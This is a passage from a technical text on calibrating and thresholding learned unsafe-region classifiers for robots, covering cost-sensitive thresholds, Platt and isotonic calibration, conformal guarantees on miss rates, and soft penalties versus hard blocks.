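Error costs can also vary by location. In the middle of an open floor, a false alarm may delay the robot by a few seconds. In the only convenient doorway, it may force a 10-minute detour, and with a slip still counted as 20 minutes, the threshold there rises to 50%. A single threshold for the whole floor would make the unsafe region too wide at the doorway or too narrow elsewhere.

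### Counting the same cost twice

Elkan also proves that rebalancing the training data can replace changing the threshold. With c = 19, an engineer can either train on the data as recorded and flag states whose predicted probability of being unsafe is above 5%, or weight unsafe examples by k = 19 and flag states above 50%. A flexible classifier should produce the same region either way.

Weighting the training and also lowering the threshold counts the cost of a miss twice. With k = 19, a score of 5% then means a true risk of 0.28%, which would be the right threshold if a miss cost 361 times as much as a false alarm (19 × 19). For the round hazard with a radius of 0.3 m and a blur of 0.03 m, the boundary moves out by 0.177 m instead of 0.088 m, and the size ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.5. This can easily happen when one person sets the training weights and another, who sees the resulting scores,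 lowers the threshold to be safe.

Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards through the threshold, so that an engineer can change the costs without retraining. Some learning methods handle rare classes poorly, though. Elkan notes that when one class is very rare, a standard decision-tree program often prunes its tree to a single node, which labels everything as the common class. In such cases the engineer can rebalance the training data, then correct the scores for the change before choosing a threshold.

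### Correcting the scores after rebalancing

Rebalancing multiplies the odds by *k*, so dividing the odds by *k* undoes it. For a score *q*, the true risk is

$$p=\frac{q}{q+k(1-q)} .$$

With k = 19, the correction gives these values:

| Score after rebalancing | True risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

The correction doesn't change the ranking of states, so it can't fix a region that is in the wrong place. The engineer can use it only to find what risk a threshold represents. It also assumes that training with a weight of *k* multiplied the odds by *k*, which may not be true if the classifier has overfitted or its training stopped early.

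The same formula can adapt scores to a place where unsafe states are rarer or more common. Here, *k* is the odds of the unsafe class in the training data divided by the odds in the new place. According to Elkan, this works only if the mix of states within each class stays the same. Adding the second hall from the earlier example halves prevalence but breaks that condition, because all the new safe states are in that hall. The formula would lower a 50% risk at the edge of the stairwell to 33%, although the stairwell is as dangerous as before.

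### Calibrating on held-out data

When the distortion has no known formula, the engineer can learn the correction from held-out states with true labels. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits a smooth curve with two parameters. If *z* is the logarithm of the score's odds, the calibrated risk is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Az+B)}} .$$

The correction for rebalancing is the special case *A* = 1 and *B* = −ln *k*. Letting *A* differ from 1 also corrects scores that are too extreme or too moderate.

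Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out states by score and, wherever a lower-scoring group contains a larger share of unsafe states than the next group, merges the two and assigns them their combined unsafe share. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve, whereas Platt scaling can be inaccurate if the real relation is not a sigmoid.

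Both methods become unstable when the held-out data contain few unsafe states. For Platt scaling, even if *A* is known, the standard error of *B* is at best about 1/√u with *u* unsafe examples. If the curve gives a state a 5% risk, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11% with five unsafe examples, or from about 4% to 6% with 100. On a hazard with a blur of 0.03 m, five unsafe examples leave the boundary uncertain by about 2.6 cm in each direction. If every unsafe example scores above every safe one, the best fit makes *A* infinitely large, so the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a point that the data barely determine. Common versions of Platt scaling limit this problem by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range.

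With isotonic regression, a single example can change which states the classifier flags. Suppose ten held-out states are sorted from lowest to highest score, and the fourth, ninth and tenth are unsafe. Isotonic regression merges the fourth state with the four safe ones above it and gives all five a risk of 20%. With a threshold of 5%, the classifier then flags seven of the ten states. Without the fourth state in the sample, it would flag only the top two. The three lowest states get a risk of exactly zero, but there are too few examples to justify that estimate.

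Smoothing makes such estimates less extreme, but it can widen the unsafe region. Elkan discusses Laplace smoothing, which estimates the risk in a group of *n* examples with *m* unsafe ones as (m + 1)/(n + 2). A corner with ten safe visits and no unsafe ones gets a risk of 1/12, or 8.3%, so a threshold of 5% flags it as unsafe. The estimate falls below the threshold only after 19 safe visits. Smoothing towards the overall share of unsafe examples avoids these false alarms, but it treats a barely visited corner as roughly as risky as the average part of the floor.

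Ramakrishnan and colleagues oversample their rare blind spots by duplicating training examples, then calibrate the risk estimates to undo the effects of oversampling. The agent can then weigh the risk of an error against the cost of asking an expert. Asking costs the same whether or not the agent needed help, so if an error costs 20 times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever the calibrated risk is above 5%.

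Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, use separate labelled data to estimate how often a violation follows each output of a safety classifier. The system then chooses the best action whose estimated violation probability stays below the user's limit. The same data also influence training, which could make the estimates too optimistic, so the framework adds a conservative test to prevent this. The paper claims up to 140 times better safety than earlier methods at the same performance, but this is the best result across three applications and a poor guide to the typical gain. It also claims that the trade-off between safety and performance improves predictably with more labelled data.

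### The price of the last miss

SafeLink, the robot-arm classifier of Hu and colleagues, raises more and more false alarms for each additional miss it avoids. Its recall at the lowest cost implies that 1,565 of the 5,792 samples were unsafe. Precision and the last two columns are calculated from that number and the published counts.

| Cost of a miss | Misses | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate | Extra false alarms per miss prevented |
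|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 94.8% | 1.9% | |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 90.8% | 3.7% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 83.3% | 7.4% | 8.7 |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 80.2% | 9.2% | 73 |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 76.5% | 11.4% | no miss prevented |

Raising the cost from 1 to 2 adds only slightly more than one false alarm for each miss it prevents, but preventing the last miss adds 73 false alarms.

The cost of 6.92 that Hu and colleagues chose isn't an estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss were 6.92 times as bad, the errors at that setting would be equivalent to 387 false alarms, compared with about 288 at a setting of 2. The chosen setting is better only if a miss is worse than 73 false alarms. That may well be true for an arm that could break, but the engineer has to judge that separately.

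One reason for the mismatch is that the stated cost isn't the weight that the method applies. Let *S* be the combined influence of the unsafe training samples at a state and *T* that of the safe ones. With a miss cost c₁ and a false-alarm cost c₂, the method flags the state when

$$(1+c_1)\,S>(1+c_2)\,T .$$

Hu and colleagues set c₂ to 1, so a cost of 6.92 gives a relative weight of 7.92/2, or about 4, and a cost of 10 gives 5.5. With these weights as *k*, the size ratio exceeds 1 by 0.22, 0.18 and 0.18 times ln *k* for costs of 2, 6.92 and 10. The outward shift is still fairly steady, but less so than with the stated costs as *k*.

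Precision is also higher because 27% of the states in these training samples are unsafe. If 5% of states were unsafe, the recall and false-alarm rate for a cost of 6.92 would give a precision of only about 37%. The extra samples near the boundary probably exaggerate the false-alarm rate, so the real precision could be higher.

A classifier can flag every unsafe training sample and still miss unsafe states between them. Hu and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out. If the score can't change by more than *L* per metre and an unsafe sample's score is below the decision threshold by a margin *m*, then every state within *m*/*L* metres of that sample is also flagged. The whole hazard is flagged if every point in it is within the smallest such distance of an unsafe sample. A higher miss cost can increase the margins, but it may also make the score steeper, so denser sampling is a more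 dependable way to meet the condition.

### Guarantees on the miss rate

One can also set the threshold directly from held-out unsafe examples, without using probabilities. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does this and gives a guarantee even if the classifier is bad.

The method assumes that the held-out unsafe states and a future unsafe state are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. With 19 held-out states, the future state has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest score. If the engineer flags everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19, the chance of missing the future state is at most 5%. With *n* held-out examples and a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the *j*-th lowest score, where *j* is ε(n + 1) rounded down. Since *j* has to be at least 1, a miss rate of 5% needs at least 19 unsafe examples, and 1% needs at least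 99.

The threshold and its guarantee depend only on the ranking of the unsafe examples, so the threshold needs no correction for rebalancing, and neither the number of safe examples nor the prevalence of the unsafe class affects the guarantee. But the unsafe examples should come from separate runs. In an experiment with a robot that could spill what it was carrying, Kim and colleagues took one short sequence of actions from each unsafe run, the one that led to the spill.

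The 5% is an average over repeated draws of the held-out set, so any particular threshold may do worse. With 19 examples, the chance that the true miss rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and the chance that it's above 10% is 14%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in a miss rate below 5% needs 59 examples with none missed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the classifier misses one, the engineer needs 93 examples in total.

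Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply this method to warning systems for robots and cars. Their version has a slightly looser guarantee and needs more than 19 unsafe examples for a 5% bound, though they recommend about 30 in practice. They argue that a guarantee that holds on average is good enough for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail together.

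They also say that the stronger kind of guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. Their formula would require about 600 examples for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. This seems too pessimistic for a classifier that misses nothing in the test, since the exact calculation requires only 59.

### How scarcity widens the region

With too few unsafe examples, a guarantee forces the engineer to flag safe states. Luo and colleagues prove that with *T* unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate ε, the false-alarm rate can't be guaranteed to fall below

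$$1-(1+T)\,\varepsilon .$$

For a guaranteed miss rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate is at least 50% with nine examples and at least 75% with four. For a miss rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate is still at least 50% with 49 examples. Nine examples alone can guarantee only a miss rate of 10%, so to reach 5% the system has to raise an alarm half the time regardless of the score. The proof covers rules that use only the order of the scores, and Luo and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds for all rules.

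The limit disappears at 19 examples for a 5% miss rate, but the region usually remains wider than necessary. Consider an invented classifier whose false-alarm rate is R⁶⁰ when its recall is *R*. It is a good classifier, with an AUROC of 0.98. At a recall of 95% it has a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but at 99% the rate is 55%. If the threshold is the lowest of *n* unsafe scores, the average false-alarm rate is

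$$\int_0^1 R^{60}\,nR^{\,n-1}\,dR=\frac{n}{n+60} .$$

A similar calculation works for the *j*-th lowest score. The average recall is 95% in every row below, and the size ratio assumes a prevalence of 5%.

| Held-out unsafe examples | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Average size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest score | 24% | 5.5 |
| 99 | 5th lowest | 9.0% | 2.7 |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 5.0% | 1.9 |
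| Unlimited | exactly 95% recall | 4.6% | 1.8 |

The flagged region is about three times as large with 19 examples as with 999, although the classifier and the guarantee are the same in each row. The lowest of 19 scores is often far lower than the threshold needs to be, and false alarms rise steeply as recall approaches 100%. Having few unsafe examples therefore widens the region here only because the engineer wants a guarantee that so few examples can barely support.

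### False-alarm rates in two warning systems

Luo and colleagues tested their method on recorded driving in Boston and Singapore, where the system had to warn when another car would come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within its bound and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. In their second test, the system predicted whether a simulated robot would fail to pick up an object. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 11%. Raising the permitted miss rate to 10% reduced the false-alarm rate to 4%. If 5% of situations were unsafe, this change would reduce the size ratio from 3.0 to 1.7.

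They then replaced the robot's scores with random numbers. The miss rate remained within its bound, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases. A paper that reports only the guarantee on misses therefore hasn't shown that its flagged region is accurate or that its warning system is usable.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) learns the unsafe region and sets its width from the same unsafe examples. A person watches a drone fly and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The final state of a stopped run is an error state, and the simplest version of the method flags every state within distance *r* of an error state. To find *r*, the method measures the distance from each of the *N* error states to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and sets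 *r* to the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, *r* is the 21st smallest distance, so four isolated failures can't increase it. At 4%, *r* is the largest distance, and one isolated failure widens the region around all the others. This widening is severe when the state has many dimensions. The drone's state has nine, so increasing *r* by 20% gives each ball about five times the volume. Tortoioli's boxes were also sized by the largest distance between neighbours, but they surrounded safe positions, so they tended to shrink the unsafe region instead.

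A second version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe example from the distance to the nearest error state, and a third uses only the safe examples. Feldman and colleagues compared all three in a simulation of a drone flying among obstacles that its controller didn't know about. In 20 repetitions with 25 unsafe runs each, every version kept the miss rate within its guaranteed limit. The version that combines both distances had the fewest false alarms at every miss rate they tried. The version that uses only safe examples did poorly because new starting points were often far from any recorded safe flight.

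They also show how to choose ε from the overall risk. If a share β of runs becomes unsafe and the warning misses at most a share ε of those, then at most a share εβ of all runs becomes unsafe without a warning. A robot that fails in 2% of its runs and may fail without warning in 0.2% needs ε = 10%, for which nine unsafe runs are enough. Collecting them would take about 450 runs. An engineer who demands a miss rate of 1% out of habit may therefore get a much wider unsafe region than the overall safety target requires.

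A guarantee can limit false alarms instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its threshold using successful runs, which are usually plentiful, and bounds the chance of flagging a new successful run as a failure. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also uses only normal runs, but it omits the correction for small samples and treats its error level as approximate. This approach directly controls the width of the unsafe region but gives no guarantee on misses. An engineer who has both successful and failed runs can calculate both thresholds. If the threshold that limits false alarms is higher than the one that limits misses, no threshold will meet both targets, and the classifier needs better inputs or more data.

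### When the policy changes

All these guarantees assume that future states come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Training a policy on the learned constraint breaks that assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the policy depends on the threshold and the data used to set the threshold depend on the policy.

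Suppose a robot crashes in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its classifier's threshold is set so that 95 of those crashes are flagged in advance. The robot then learns to avoid every flagged state. In the best case, only the five unflagged crashes remain. The robot is much safer, but the same classifier now misses every remaining crash, so its miss rate has risen from 5% to 100%. There may be more than five crashes if the robot's new routes also lead past hazards that it used to avoid by chance.

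Recalibrating needs fresh unsafe runs, which are now harder to get. Collecting 19 takes about 190 runs when the robot fails in 10% of them, but 3,800 when it fails in 0.5%. The alternative is to add a safety margin for the change in policy. For a robot that moves among people or vehicles, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* sets the next distance to keep as

$$r_{j+1}=q_j+M_{j+1},$$

where q_j is the distance calibrated under the current policy and M_{j+1} allows for the effect of the update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of offset for controllers that keep a system inside a safe set. It assumes a known limit on how much a change of policy can change a run's score, and a cautious limit makes the region wider. If the calibrated distance is 0.5 m and the offset 0.2 m, the area around each person almost doubles. Small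 policy updates need smaller offsets, so a robot that learns gradually can keep a narrower region.

### A penalty or a block

How much excess width matters depends on how the robot uses the flag. A soft penalty subtracts points from the reward for each flagged step, while a hard block forbids the step. If a falsely flagged patch takes ten steps to cross, the penalty is 0.1 points per step and a detour would lose the robot 3 points, a robot with a soft penalty crosses and loses 1 point. With a hard block it has to take the detour, and if there is none, as in the example of the closed gap between two hazards, it can't reach its goal.

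The controller of Hu and colleagues blocks every forbidden action and, at each moment, picks the permitted action closest to the one the robot would otherwise take. Their safety proof requires the robot to start outside the flagged region and to always have a permitted action. A region that is too wide can violate both conditions, for instance by covering the robot's current state. After each change in the hazards, Hu and colleagues therefore add that state as a safe example and check that the miss cost isn't high enough to flag it. In their simulation, the miss cost went from 6.92 to 5.32, then 3.66, then 4.45 as the unsafe region expanded three times, and the arm reached its target without a collision.

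A soft penalty needs no threshold if the scores are calibrated. The engineer sets the penalty for each step by multiplying its risk by the penalty for a violation. If a violation has a penalty of 20 points, a state with a 5% risk gets a penalty of 1 point and one with a 0.5% risk gets 0.1. States in the blurred area around a hazard then get a small penalty instead of being forbidden. Tortoioli's retrained robots had a soft penalty, which may be one reason they did well with imperfect regions.

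As with any penalty, the robot will still cross a real hazard if it expects enough reward. The penalty can also grow during training if the algorithm adjusts it to enforce a cost limit, as PPO-Lagrangian does. If the limit is zero, any false alarm on a necessary route keeps raising the penalty until it effectively blocks the route.

A hard block seems right for a stairwell, where one mistake destroys the robot, even though it is sensitive to the width of the learned unsafe region. The engineer should check which routes the block closes. For a patch of oil that delays the robot by a few seconds, a soft penalty is usually enough, and the engineer should check how often the robot drives through the oil.
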